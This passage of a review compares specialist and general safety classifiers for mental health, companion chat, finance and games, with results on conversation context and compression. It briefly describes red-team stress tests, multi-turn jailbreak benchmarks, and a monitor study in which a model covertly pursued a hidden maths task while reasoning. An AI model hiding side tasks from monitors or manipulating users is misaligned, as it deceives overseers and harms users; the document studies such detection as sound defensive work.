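The AUROC figures are uncertain for the same reason. With this many messages, a standard approximation gives standard errors of about 0.014 for MindGuard 8B and 0.018 for Llama Guard 3 8B, while their AUROCs differ by only 0.012. This difference is probably more reliable than those errors suggest, because both models scored the same messages. But the unsafe messages come from only about 17 conversations, and messages from one conversation resemble each other, which makes the difference less reliable. There is good evidence that MindGuard beats Qwen3Guard with its own list, but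 weaker evidence that it beats a well-prompted Llama Guard 3 8B.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because even experts with the same written definitions can disagree about when distress becomes a crisis. The three psychologists all agreed on 94.4% of messages. At least one dissented on the remaining 64 or so, which is more than the number finally labeled unsafe. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57. It is low because almost every message is safe, so raters would agree on most of them by chance.

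### When the patient brings up a crisis

Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether MindGuard improves a chat model's replies. They wrote 145 scripts for a language model playing a patient, 67 about self-harm and 78 about harm to others, and ran each five times, for 725 conversations. Each conversation began with an ordinary topic, such as stress at work. At a set turn, a hidden instruction told the simulated patient to bring up a suicide plan or a veiled threat. An attack counted as successful if the chat model carried on with ordinary therapy and made no immediate safety intervention. The researchers also recorded harmful engagement, meaning replies that might normalise or encourage the dangerous behaviour.

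With the chat model GLM-4.6 and no classifier, 25.1% of the attacks succeeded. MindGuard 4B reduced this to 7.6%, and the best general classifier in this test, gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, reduced it to about 14%. MindGuard also reduced harmful engagement from 13.7% to 3.3%, while the best general classifier halved it. MindGuard had the lowest rates with two other chat models as well.

This test favours MindGuard in two ways. First, every script contains a crisis and the results don't penalise unnecessary interventions, so a classifier that flagged every message would look excellent. Second, GLM-4.6 judged whether each attack had succeeded after labelling MindGuard's training data, so MindGuard had been trained to label crises as its judge does. The turn-level results are better evidence because psychologists labelled that test, which avoids the second problem.

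*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, a later study by the same company, used psychologists throughout and included harmless conversations. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B classifier by MindGuard's method on revised data, and had GPT-5-chat check each of its flags before the system acted on it. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations and judged the replies. The system had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 15%, counted by conversation. With the system on, the estimated chance that a psychologist would judge the response to a crisis appropriate rose from 28% to 88% for the chat model Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat.

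Those gains are large, but they come from comparing chat models with and without the whole system, which also supplies a detailed protocol for the reply. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of a specialist classifier over a general one. A general model also does part of the detection, since GPT-5-chat can overrule the classifier's flags. Areias and colleagues counted a turn as risky if at least one psychologist flagged it. The system raised its first flag an average of about two turns after the psychologists did, though the median delay was zero.

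### Harms missing from the general list

A general classifier may also fail because it wasn't set up to detect the harm in question. Verily, a health technology company, built a filter for eight kinds of mental health crisis, including psychosis, neglect and eating disorders. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares the filter with OpenAI's and NVIDIA's moderation models. The filter is a GPT-type language model that relies heavily on prompting, so at least part of its specialisation comes from its instructions.

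The first test set has 1,800 simulated messages, and the second has 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset. Half of the messages in each set are crisis messages. Two clinicians labelled each set. Both sets contain only single messages, without any surrounding conversation.

| Filter | Recall, Verily's messages | False positive rate, Verily's messages | Recall, Aegis messages | False positive rate, Aegis messages |
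|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

OpenAI's low recall on Verily's messages is partly due to differences in coverage. It flagged 92% of the messages about violence to others but only 10% of those about neglect, which is not one of its categories. But it also flagged fewer of the messages about suicide, which is one of its categories, than Verily did (68% compared with 94%).

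Verily's messages were also fairly easy. Just over 91% of the crisis messages state the danger outright, and the harmless ones are about things like appointments, insurance and test results. The filter's false positive rate of 0.8% on them is weak evidence of how it would treat a patient describing past abuse. On the Aegis messages, which Verily didn't write, the rate rose to 14.1%. The three filters' false positive rates do not differ significantly there, but Verily's recall is still significantly higher. NVIDIA's model may have had an advantage on this set, because some of the messages came from its training data.

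Nelson and colleagues also projected each filter's precision if 2% of messages were crises. With the error rates measured on Verily's own messages, precision would be 72% for Verily's filter and 90% for OpenAI's, because OpenAI's flags so few messages. With the error rates measured on the Aegis messages, precision would be 12% for Verily, 15% for OpenAI and 14% for NVIDIA, so roughly seven out of eight flags would be wrong with any of the three filters. Verily's filter would miss fewer crises, but it would not spare human reviewers much work.

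The gap in coverage is even wider for companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner. *CompanionSafe* uses a list of 13 harms, including disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity by the companion. To collect examples, its developers had a language model play users who pressed for a particular harmful behaviour, and tested ten models as the companion. The share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose from 9.8% after one turn to 28.1% after seven. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so at the first reply.

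The developers then trained Llama Guard 3 8B on the failures to make CompanionGuard, and tested it on 857 examples, 528 of them unsafe. Accuracy is the share of correct safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the 13 harms and the safe class, so it also measures whether the classifier names the right harm. All the models in the table received or learned the list of 13 harms.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1 |
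|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 73.5 | 77.5 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4 | 73.5 | 51.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 59.6 | 58.5 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 51.8 | 43.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 46.7 | 26.4 | 20.2 |

CompanionGuard is far better than the general guard models, especially on the four harms specific to companions. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored zero on all four, even with the list, while CompanionGuard reached an F1 of 78 on control and 76 on infidelity, but only 24 on disregard.

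CompanionGuard is less impressive at simply detecting unsafe replies. Its F1 is 77.5, but flagging every reply would score 76.2, because 62% of the test examples are unsafe. Two general chat models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, score slightly higher than CompanionGuard without special training, though they are presumably much more expensive to run on every reply.

The test set also contains no conversations that stayed safe to the end. Every safe example is the early part of an unsafe conversation, so CompanionGuard's false positive rate on ordinary companion chat is unknown. Claude Sonnet 5 supplied the labels by judging the full conversations, but it matched only 72% of them when tested as a classifier, probably because as judge it was looking for one particular harmful behaviour in each conversation. CompanionGuard's advantage carries over to AICompanionBench, a collection of real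 companion chats from outside the project, though performance is lower there. Its F1 was 59.3, against 30.4 for Llama Guard 3 with the same list.

### Outside the domain

An operator who relies on a domain-specific classifier also needs to know how it handles content outside its domain. ExpGuard is the only one of these classifiers with published results on general safety tests. Choi and colleagues ran it on eight public test sets, where it averaged an F1 of 85.7 on prompts and 78.5 on replies, compared with 84.2 and 78.8 for WildGuard. On prompts, each classifier scored higher than the other on the test set that shares a source with its own training data, so the two are about equal.

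In the pharmacy calculation, the general classifier was worth keeping because the specialist lost much of its recall outside its field. ExpGuard appears to lose almost no recall outside its field, at least if its recall follows its F1. A bank that used ExpGuard would have little reason to run WildGuard on any turn, including the first.

This is probably due to the general samples that make up about 65% of ExpGuard's training set. Removing the human-written ones lowered the average on public prompts from 85.7 to 81.3 but left the score on prompts from the three fields almost unchanged (93.4 against 93.3), so the general data evidently did not hurt performance inside the domain.

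MindGuard started as a general classifier and was then trained further on therapy dialogues alone. Its test conversations are all therapy too. It may still recognise a request for malware as harmful, but none of its three labels is for that kind of harm. CompanionGuard has more labels, including hate speech, substance abuse and privacy violations, but its developers tested it only on companion chats.

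## Can a general classifier match it when given the domain's rules or data?

Llama Guard 3 8B came close to MindGuard when its prompt contained the psychologists' definitions, so an operator may get much of a specialist's accuracy from a general classifier. The simplest way is to supply the domain's written rules with each message. The operator can also add examples from the domain to a general model's training data, or use a model trained on other subjects and hope that its accuracy carries over.

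### Supplying written rules

Suppose the pharmacy forbids its chatbot from explaining how to medicate people without their knowledge. With a flexible-policy classifier, the pharmacy puts this rule in the classifier's prompt, along with its other rules, the text to judge and the required answer format.

Roblox Guard 1.0, from the games company Roblox, works this way. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained it from Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model, on 384,233 examples. Some came from three public safety datasets, each with its own list of harms. The team kept these lists separate so that the model would learn to work with many policies. They also varied the order of the label, harm category and reasoning in its output so that it would not depend on one format.

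Roblox Guard had mixed results on public tests with policies that were not in its training data. Of seven classifiers, it had the highest F1 on ToxicChat (79.1) and on SafeRLHF (69.9), which tests moderation of replies. But it came last on OpenAI's moderation dataset (70.3) and sixth on XSTest (86.4), which measures overreaction to harmless prompts.

SingGuard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, also names the rule that the text breaks. In its slow mode, it gives a provisional verdict, summarises the content, marks each rule as broken, not broken or not applicable, and then gives a final verdict. Its fast mode skips the reasoning. The hybrid mode starts with a one-word verdict and a measure of confidence:

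s = p(verdict) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each word. If s reaches a threshold the operator chooses, the model stops there, and otherwise it goes on to reason.

The reasoning may merely justify the provisional verdict. To counter this, SingGuard adds a second stage of training that rewards a correct final verdict but leaves the first word out of the update. The model can then earn the reward by correcting itself.

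*SingGuard* tests how well the SingGuard model follows new rules on 2,000 examples, each with its own short policy. The text breaks a newly written rule in half of the examples and breaks none in the rest. Within each group, half of the examples would normally count as harmful under the model's built-in policy and half as harmless. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts reported in the paper. The two Qwen models are general models without safety training of this kind.

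| Model | Breaks a new rule, normally harmful | Breaks a new rule, normally harmless | Breaks no rule, normally harmful | Breaks no rule, normally harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.4 | 38.0 | 73.8 | 94.4 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 64.8 | 51.8 | 73.6 | 93.2 | 70.9 |
| SingGuard, fast | 76.4 | 54.2 | 68.0 | 89.2 | 72.0 |
| SingGuard, hybrid | 76.6 | 56.3 | 71.1 | 91.3 | 73.8 |
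| SingGuard, slow | 75.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 91.6 | 74.2 |

For a specialised service, the most important column covers text that is normally harmless but breaks a new rule, because a domain's own rules often forbid things that general lists allow. Even in slow mode, SingGuard missed 43% of these violations. Over all 2,000 examples, its recall was 66% and its false positive rate 18%, compared with 45% and 16% for Qwen3-VL 8B. Training in policy-following therefore raised recall substantially and false positives only slightly, but SingGuard still falls well short of what a counselling service would need. These examples were probably harder than ordinary traffic, since every policy also contained rules that did not apply.

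A long policy makes the task harder. SingGuard found that checking each category's rules separately was more reliable than putting them all in one prompt, where unrelated rules interfere with each other. But each check needs its own run of the model, so a policy with twenty categories would need twenty runs. SingGuard instead processes all the rules in one run while preventing the model from connecting one rule with another.

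OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the label is right under every policy.

| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, OpenAI moderation dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal classifier) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
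| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The figures in the first column understate accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% correct per policy, though OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. OpenAI trained the two gpt-oss models in the last rows further to make gpt-oss-safeguard. That training added 11 to 14 points on the test with several policies, but only 2.5 to 4 points on the two public datasets.

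These are OpenAI's own results from October 2025. In the MindGuard and CompanionGuard tests, the 20B model did far worse than the specialists, though the 120B model came fairly close to MindGuard. Classifying from a written policy therefore seems to require a capable model.

OpenAI offers ready-made policies for services used by teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. Developers can paste these into the prompt and adapt them instead of writing every rule themselves.

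### Adding examples from the domain

Roblox's policy covers 25 categories of harm. Some, such as soliciting donations or directing users to other platforms, rarely appear in public safety data. To cover them, Nandwana and colleagues gave the policy to a language model, which wrote prompts designed to make a chat model violate it. Other models wrote the replies and labelled them. This produced about 174,000 examples, or 45% of the training set.

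The team then retrained Roblox Guard without these examples and compared the two versions on 2,872 exchanges in which staff had tried to make a chat model misbehave. Policy experts labeled the exchanges.

| Classifier | F1 on Roblox's test set |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 55.5 |
| Roblox Guard without the synthetic examples | 20.3 |
| WildGuard | 15.1 |
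| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.5 |

The fall from 79.6 to 20.3 suggests that a written policy was a poor substitute for examples. The weaker version had also been trained to apply policies from its prompt, but only on the public datasets. However, the retraining removed nearly half the data as well as the knowledge of Roblox's rules, so some of the drop on Roblox's test is probably a loss of general ability. The model's F1 on WildGuard's general test of replies also fell, from 80.6 to 68.3, and it gave no valid answers on HarmBench, another general test.

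GPT-4o scored 66.3 without training on Roblox's examples, so a stronger general model can make up much of the difference. The very low scores of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are harder to interpret, because Nandwana and colleagues do not make clear whether each competitor received Roblox's policy or used its own. They also say Roblox Guard scored 79.6 without task-specific tuning, although they had trained it on examples written from the same policy.

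The evidence from finance, medicine and law is similar. *SingGuard* reports results for several newer general classifiers on a test set it calls ExpGuardTest. This appears to be the test set Choi and colleagues built for ExpGuard, because WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 have almost the same prompt scores in both studies. In the table, ExpGuard's scores come from Choi and colleagues and the rest from *SingGuard*.

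| Classifier | F1, prompts | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Granite Guardian | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| SingGuard 8B | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 83.0 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 69.5 | 84.6 |

On prompts, ExpGuard still leads Qwen3Guard, a newer general classifier, by more than ten points. Granite Guardian comes close to ExpGuard, but probably by flagging liberally, since it scored only 72.7 on XSTest, where WildGuard scored 95.0. SingGuard's score of 89.4 may be partly due to domain examples, because its developers used the training portions of some datasets they later tested it on, possibly including ExpGuard's.

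The specialist loses most of its advantage on replies. ExpGuard scores about one point above Qwen3Guard in strict mode and about one point below SingGuard. These comparisons are less reliable than those on prompts, because WildGuard scores 90.0 here but only 77.4 in Choi and colleagues' study. Still, the result agrees with their finding that removing the domain data barely lowered ExpGuard's score on replies. An operator who mainly needs to check replies may gain little from a specialist in these fields.

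### Training on other subjects

If skill carried over from one subject to another, an operator could avoid collecting domain examples altogether. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 8 to 235 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on four tasks:

- detecting requests for help with chemical weapons
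- detecting requests for help with cyberattacks
- detecting harmful actions by AI agents that the user had not asked for
- judging whether film reviews were positive

Each copy learned to answer a classification question with a 1 or a 0. Martin and Roger then tested the copies on AI agents in two settings that none of them had seen in training. Training on cyberattacks improved performance 75% as much as training on agents directly. Training on less similar subjects helped less.

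A second test used a model's reasoning about biology questions, in which it sometimes covertly worked on a maths problem. The copy trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on this test. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on the task, so the improvement may have little to do with the subject of the training data.

Adding data from a related subject to the target domain's data also helped. Cyberattack examples improved detection of harmful agents even when they outnumbered the agent examples 14 to 1. A pharmacy with only a few thousand labelled conversations might similarly benefit from general data on drug misuse, though Martin and Roger did not test medicine, finance or law.

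Some of their models also applied the training task too broadly, an error that matters for specialist classifiers. A model trained on cyberattacks flagged chemical harms and misinformation even when prompted to check only for cyberattacks. In the pharmacy conversation, this might help a medicines classifier catch the threatening text to the sister, but it would also make the classifier's flags harder to interpret.

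Other models kept applying the rule they had learned in training after the prompt changed. When Martin and Roger showed a trained model familiar cyberattack data and asked whether the user was French, it still tended to answer yes when the request was harmful. The model had answered correctly before this training. A pharmacy that trains a classifier on its own conversations and later puts a new rule in the prompt could have the same problem, because the new conversations will look just like the training data.

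Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both errors, with a small loss of accuracy on the original task. In one experiment, the classification examples had little effect when mixed with ordinary instructions, because the 3,000 examples supplied one training token each while the 200,000 instructions supplied about 800 million tokens in total. Training on the classification examples first preserved most of their benefit.

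Even within one subject, a classifier can fail when the same harm appears in a different kind of input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, including a prompt, a reply, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard to represent the different forms of each case similarly. The table gives F1 scores on three tests, one on agent logs in an unfamiliar format and two on compliance with written policies.

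| Classifier | Agent logs (ATBench) | Policies (PolicyGuardBench) | Policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B (specialist in agent logs) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B (specialist in policy violations) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard kept nearly all of its base model's accuracy on ordinary prompts and replies, and it came close to GPT-5.2 on two of the three tests. The two specialists still beat UniGuard on their own kinds of test, PolicyGuard by 23 points. But PolicyGuard scored only 7.1 on agent logs, so a specialist can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of input.

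Pham and colleagues claim transfer between kinds of input, but not between subjects. For a pharmacy, their results are mainly a warning about training a classifier on single questions and then using it on whole conversations.

### How long a verdict takes

Farinhas and colleagues argue that large reasoning classifiers are too slow for live use. The measured times support this for classifiers that write out long reasoning, but they don't show that the classifiers are slow because of their size.

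| Classifier | What it writes | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard, fast | Verdict and rule | 0.43 s |
| SingGuard, hybrid | Verdict, and reasoning if unsure | 0.67 s |
| Roblox Guard | About 20 tokens | 0.87 s |
| SingGuard, slow | Verdict, reasoning and rule | 7.28 s |

Roblox Guard's time comes from ten runs on a rented Amazon server with a 770-token prompt. It isn't directly comparable with SingGuard's times because *SingGuard* doesn't specify the hardware. But SingGuard's modes can be compared with each other, and reasoning makes the same model about 17 times slower. Checking the user's message and then the reply in slow mode would take nearly 15 seconds per turn.

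The number of parameters is a poor guide to speed. OpenAI's Hugging Face page *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* says the larger gpt-oss-safeguard has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, while the smaller one uses 3.6 billion. Both use fewer per token than an 8B model such as Roblox Guard, which uses all its parameters every time. But the larger model needs much more memory. TechInformed reports that it fits on a single H100, an expensive data-centre chip, while the smaller one runs on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI gives no times for either model, but both write out their reasoning before the verdict, which is likely to cause most of the delay.

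Hybrid reasoning avoids much of this delay. SingGuard's hybrid mode is nearly as accurate as its slow mode on new policies (73.8% against 74.2%) and takes less than a tenth of the time, averaging 0.67 seconds. That average implies that the model reasoned at the usual length on at most about 9% of items. But users whose messages required that reasoning would still wait seven seconds or more, and in a counselling service those messages may be the ones that most need a quick answer.

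This approach also depends on the model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Every public classifier they tested had a gap of more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input. UniGuard, which they had trained partly to reduce this gap, averaged about 8 points. A classifier with a 30-point gap could skip the reasoning on messages where it would help.

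Another option is to run the slow check in the background, as OpenAI does with its Safety Reasoner for some content. Users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe, but by then the user may have read a dangerous reply.

Reasoning doesn't always improve a classifier enough to justify the delay. On ordinary tests with fixed policies, SingGuard's slow mode was barely better than its fast mode on prompts (an F1 of 87.9 against 87.4) and slightly worse on replies (87.0 against 87.7). The slow mode helped more when the rules were new. Martin and Roger found a larger benefit on agent logs, where reasoning clearly beat one-word answers. Training their models on one-word answers also improved performance with reasoning. After training on cyberattacks alone, the 8B model's AUROC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94 on a new task. A classifier for a familiar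 domain with settled rules can probably do without reasoning, but one that has to interpret new rules or long, complicated records may need it.

### When a dedicated model is worth building

A dedicated model costs more at the start but can cost less per message. Suppose experts label 5,812 messages, the size of MindGuard's training set, at an invented price of $2 each, or about $11,600. Suppose also that a computer costs $2 an hour and handles one message at a time. At SingGuard's speeds, a verdict with full reasoning would cost about 0.40 cents and a fast one about 0.02 cents. If the dedicated model is as quick as the fast mode, the savings over full reasoning would cover the cost of labeling after about 3 million messages.

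Compared with the hybrid mode, it needs about 87 million, because it saves so little on each message. Real servers handle many messages at once, which reduces the computing time per message and raises both figures. For most services, then, saving computing time is a weak argument for building a dedicated model unless the alternative reasons about every message. Such reasoning can use a lot of computing at scale. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some of its recent launches.

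A strict time limit can justify a dedicated model at much lower traffic. If every verdict has to arrive within half a second, full reasoning is impossible and even the hybrid mode will sometimes be late. That leaves only fast classifiers, and a fast general one may not apply unfamiliar rules well enough. SingGuard's fast mode missed 46% of the violations of new rules in normally harmless text. Training on examples of those violations should reduce the misses without adding delay.

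Whether a general classifier can match a specialist depends on the quality of the specialist's training labels. Roblox used language models to label its synthetic examples and checked their quality against GPT-4o. Measured against human experts, GPT-4o had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%. A classifier trained on such labels will tend to learn the same mistakes. If no experts are available to correct them, the operator may do just as well by giving its policy directly to a strong general model. An operator that trains on synthetic labels still needs some expert labels to tell whether the specialist is better than the general model.

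Finally, the rules have to stay stable long enough for the savings to cover the cost of the labels. In the invented example, a pharmacy with a million messages a month would need about three months to recover that cost compared with using full reasoning, and more than seven years compared with the hybrid mode. If a regulator changed the rules on selling painkillers after two months, the pharmacy would have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier. Adding the new rule to the prompt might not be enough, because the classifier could keep applying the old one.

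## How does the earlier conversation help or mislead a classifier?

A classifier with the right rules can still give the wrong verdict if it reads the wrong part of the conversation. If it reads only "How many before she'd notice?", it misses the fact that the customer's mother takes warfarin. Giving it the whole conversation supplies that fact but also adds a lot of irrelevant text, which can hide a harmful message or make a harmless one look suspicious.

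### Carrying information from turn to turn

Context carryover is the use of information from earlier turns to interpret or classify the current message. The term comes from work on voice assistants. *Contextual Slot Carryover for Disparate Schemas* (Naik, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes a carryover method from Amazon's Alexa team. The assistant stores the details of a request in named slots, such as a city slot with the value "San Francisco". In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, then about Mexican restaurants nearby, and finally for directions. The restaurant search needs the city from the weather request, and the directions need the restaurant's name, which came from the assistant's own reply.

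For each slot in the recent turns, the model estimates the probability that it matters to the current request, and carries it over if the probability is above 0.5. Most slots don't matter; on average, a turn in the data had about 0.4 relevant slots and 4 irrelevant ones. Copying every slot from the most recent turn gave 92.5% recall but only 17% precision, while the best trained model reached 94.7% recall and 75.8% precision. That model was less accurate when the user moved from one service to another, such as from weather to restaurants (an F1 of 72.2, compared with 86.1 within a single service).

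Sharaf, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Lingual Approaches to Reference Resolution in Dialogue Systems*, call the task context carryover. In one of their examples, a user asks for a museum in San Francisco, and the assistant suggests the Exploratorium. When the user then asks for the address, the name and the city are still relevant, but the request for a museum no longer is.

A moderation classifier usually receives plain text instead of slots, so it has to identify which earlier words matter while it classifies the current message.

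### One changed message, two right answers

The same final message can need different treatment depending on what came before. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collects 195 everyday conversations, each with three or four user messages and at least one picture. The user never means any harm, but something earlier in the conversation makes a routine request risky. For example, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it. The board looks empty in the later photo, but nobody has said it is clean.

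For a paired test, the team edited one earlier user message in each of 60 of these conversations to make two versions, one with the risk and one without. The final request, the pictures and the assistant's earlier replies stayed the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. Four chat models answered both versions three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the replies by whether they told the user to go ahead.

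| Chat model | Told the user to go ahead, risk present | Told the user to go ahead, risk gone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Changing one earlier message raised the share of go-ahead replies by 64 to 72 percentage points. An output classifier that reads only the final request and a reply of "Yes, go ahead" would get the same input in both versions of the conversation, so it must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

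The test used chat models, though, and most classifiers are much smaller than these four. Size seems to matter a great deal for this skill. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the risk safely in 92.7% of all 195 conversations, while two Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, a common size for a classifier, did so in 2.9% and 6.2%. A classifier of that size might do better than these figures suggest, because spotting a dangerous reply may be easier than thinking of the warning unprompted.

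### How much of the conversation to include

Checking only the latest message takes the least computation. Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail* describes a component for websites built with the Drupal software. By default, the component sends only the latest user message to a moderation service. At turn 4 of the pharmacy conversation, the service would receive "How many before she'd notice?" with no mention of a drug or a mother. The site's administrator can have every user message checked, but the component sends each one separately, so the service would never receive "She's on warfarin" and "How many before she'd notice?" together.

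Inworld's *Moderation* documents a commercial service that also reads only the last message by default. A developer can set it to read the last few messages or the whole conversation, but Inworld recommends the default for live chat because longer input takes more time.

In *CONSCENDI*, Sun, Nair and colleagues (2023) used a slightly wider window, the last two turns, for classifiers that check whether an assistant for restaurants, buses or flights has broken one of its rules, such as a ban on mentioning special offers. They argue that the assistant's latest reply alone can lack important context, while more turns add delay. On kinds of violation missing from its training data, their largest classifier identified the right rule, or the absence of a violation, in 93% to 96% of cases. But the team chose rules that a classifier could check within a couple of turns, so the test could not show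 what a classifier misses when it doesn't see earlier turns.

With a two-turn window, the pharmacy classifier's input at turn 4 would start at "And ibuprofen?", one message after the user mentioned warfarin. Warfarin might still appear in the input, because the chat model's answer about ibuprofen would probably name both drugs. A short window that includes replies can therefore contain information from earlier turns.

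Another option is to keep the first message and the most recent turns. Inworld's service does this when the selected text is longer than about 3 kilobytes, or roughly 500 English words. Keeping the first message is reasonable because it often states the subject. But if the pharmacy conversation ran to twenty turns, the classifier would get the greeting about the mother's tablets and miss the mention of warfarin. The service returns a normal verdict with no sign that it skipped anything, so a developer who selected the whole conversation could easily believe that the classifier had read all of it.

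MindGuard reads the whole conversation so far. This avoids the gaps, but the classifier has to reread the old turns every time. If each turn adds L tokens, the total it reads over n turns is

L + 2L + … + nL = Ln(n + 1)/2

For 20 turns of 150 tokens that comes to 31,500 tokens, compared with 3,000 if it reads each turn once. (Servers can store some of the intermediate results, which reduces the extra work.)

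Developers sometimes hide the earlier conversation from a classifier by accident. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* offers separate endpoints, or addresses for requests, for raw text and for conversations. A developer who sends each message to the raw-text endpoint removes the history without changing the classifier. The classifier may also not see pictures. Inworld's service rejects them. All 16 chat models that Deng and colleagues tested handled the risks less safely without the pictures, by as much as 41 percentage points.

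### Compressing the conversation

An operator can condense the whole conversation instead of dropping old turns. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S* ("multi-turn to single-turn"), removes the chat model's replies and combines the user's messages into a single list. The list can use hyphens or numbers, or be written as short Python code with one variable per message. Kim trained three general classifiers on 779 conversations in each format, and also on the full conversations for comparison.

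The main test was SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn jailbreaks. Full conversations averaged 3,000 to 3,300 tokens, and the compressed versions averaged 173 to 288. The table shows recall, averaged over three training runs.

| Classifier | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
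| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

Kim emphasises the result for Qwen3Guard with hyphens, which used 94.6% fewer tokens and had much higher recall. The other results in the table make it doubtful that compression caused that gain. Qwen3Guard's recall was only 33.6% with the numbered list, which contains the same messages. The other two classifiers lost recall in every format, and Nemotron's recall with hyphens ranged from 43% to 90% between training runs.

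The scoring may also have lowered Qwen3Guard's recall on full conversations. Kim counts a case as detected only if the output contains the word "unsafe", so any output of "controversial", the model's middle level, counted as a miss.

Kim also reports only recall on SafeDialBench, so it's unclear how many harmless conversations the 93.8% version would flag. On a smaller test of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard 3 with hyphens had 98.0% recall and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless conversations. Both figures come from a single training run. The same classifier had 24.1% recall on SafeDialBench, which suggests that good results on one collection of attacks may not carry over to another.

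The compressed lists do save tokens, and the savings are even larger in training. Training on full conversations requires a language model to write any missing replies, and the classifier is then trained on the conversation as it stood after each turn. Kim estimates that this would take 15.7 million tokens for the 779 conversations, compared with 169,000 for the compressed lists.

Kim acknowledges that the discarded replies may contain evidence, such as a chat model starting to comply with a harmful request. Users also refer to replies. If the pharmacy's chatbot offered two painkillers and the user wrote "the second one, then", a list of user messages wouldn't show which drug the user meant. In the Alexa example, too, the restaurant's name appeared only in the assistant's reply.

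Deng and colleagues tested chat models by putting all of a user's messages and pictures into one request. The average share of conversations the models handled safely barely changed, from 57.4% to 56.2%. Seven models improved and nine got worse.

### Harm in a long text

A longer window gives the classifier more context, but it also makes any harmful passage a smaller share of the text. The resulting loss of detection is called dilution. For example, a harmful message of 60 words makes up 24% of a 250-word text but 0.75% of an 8,000-word one.

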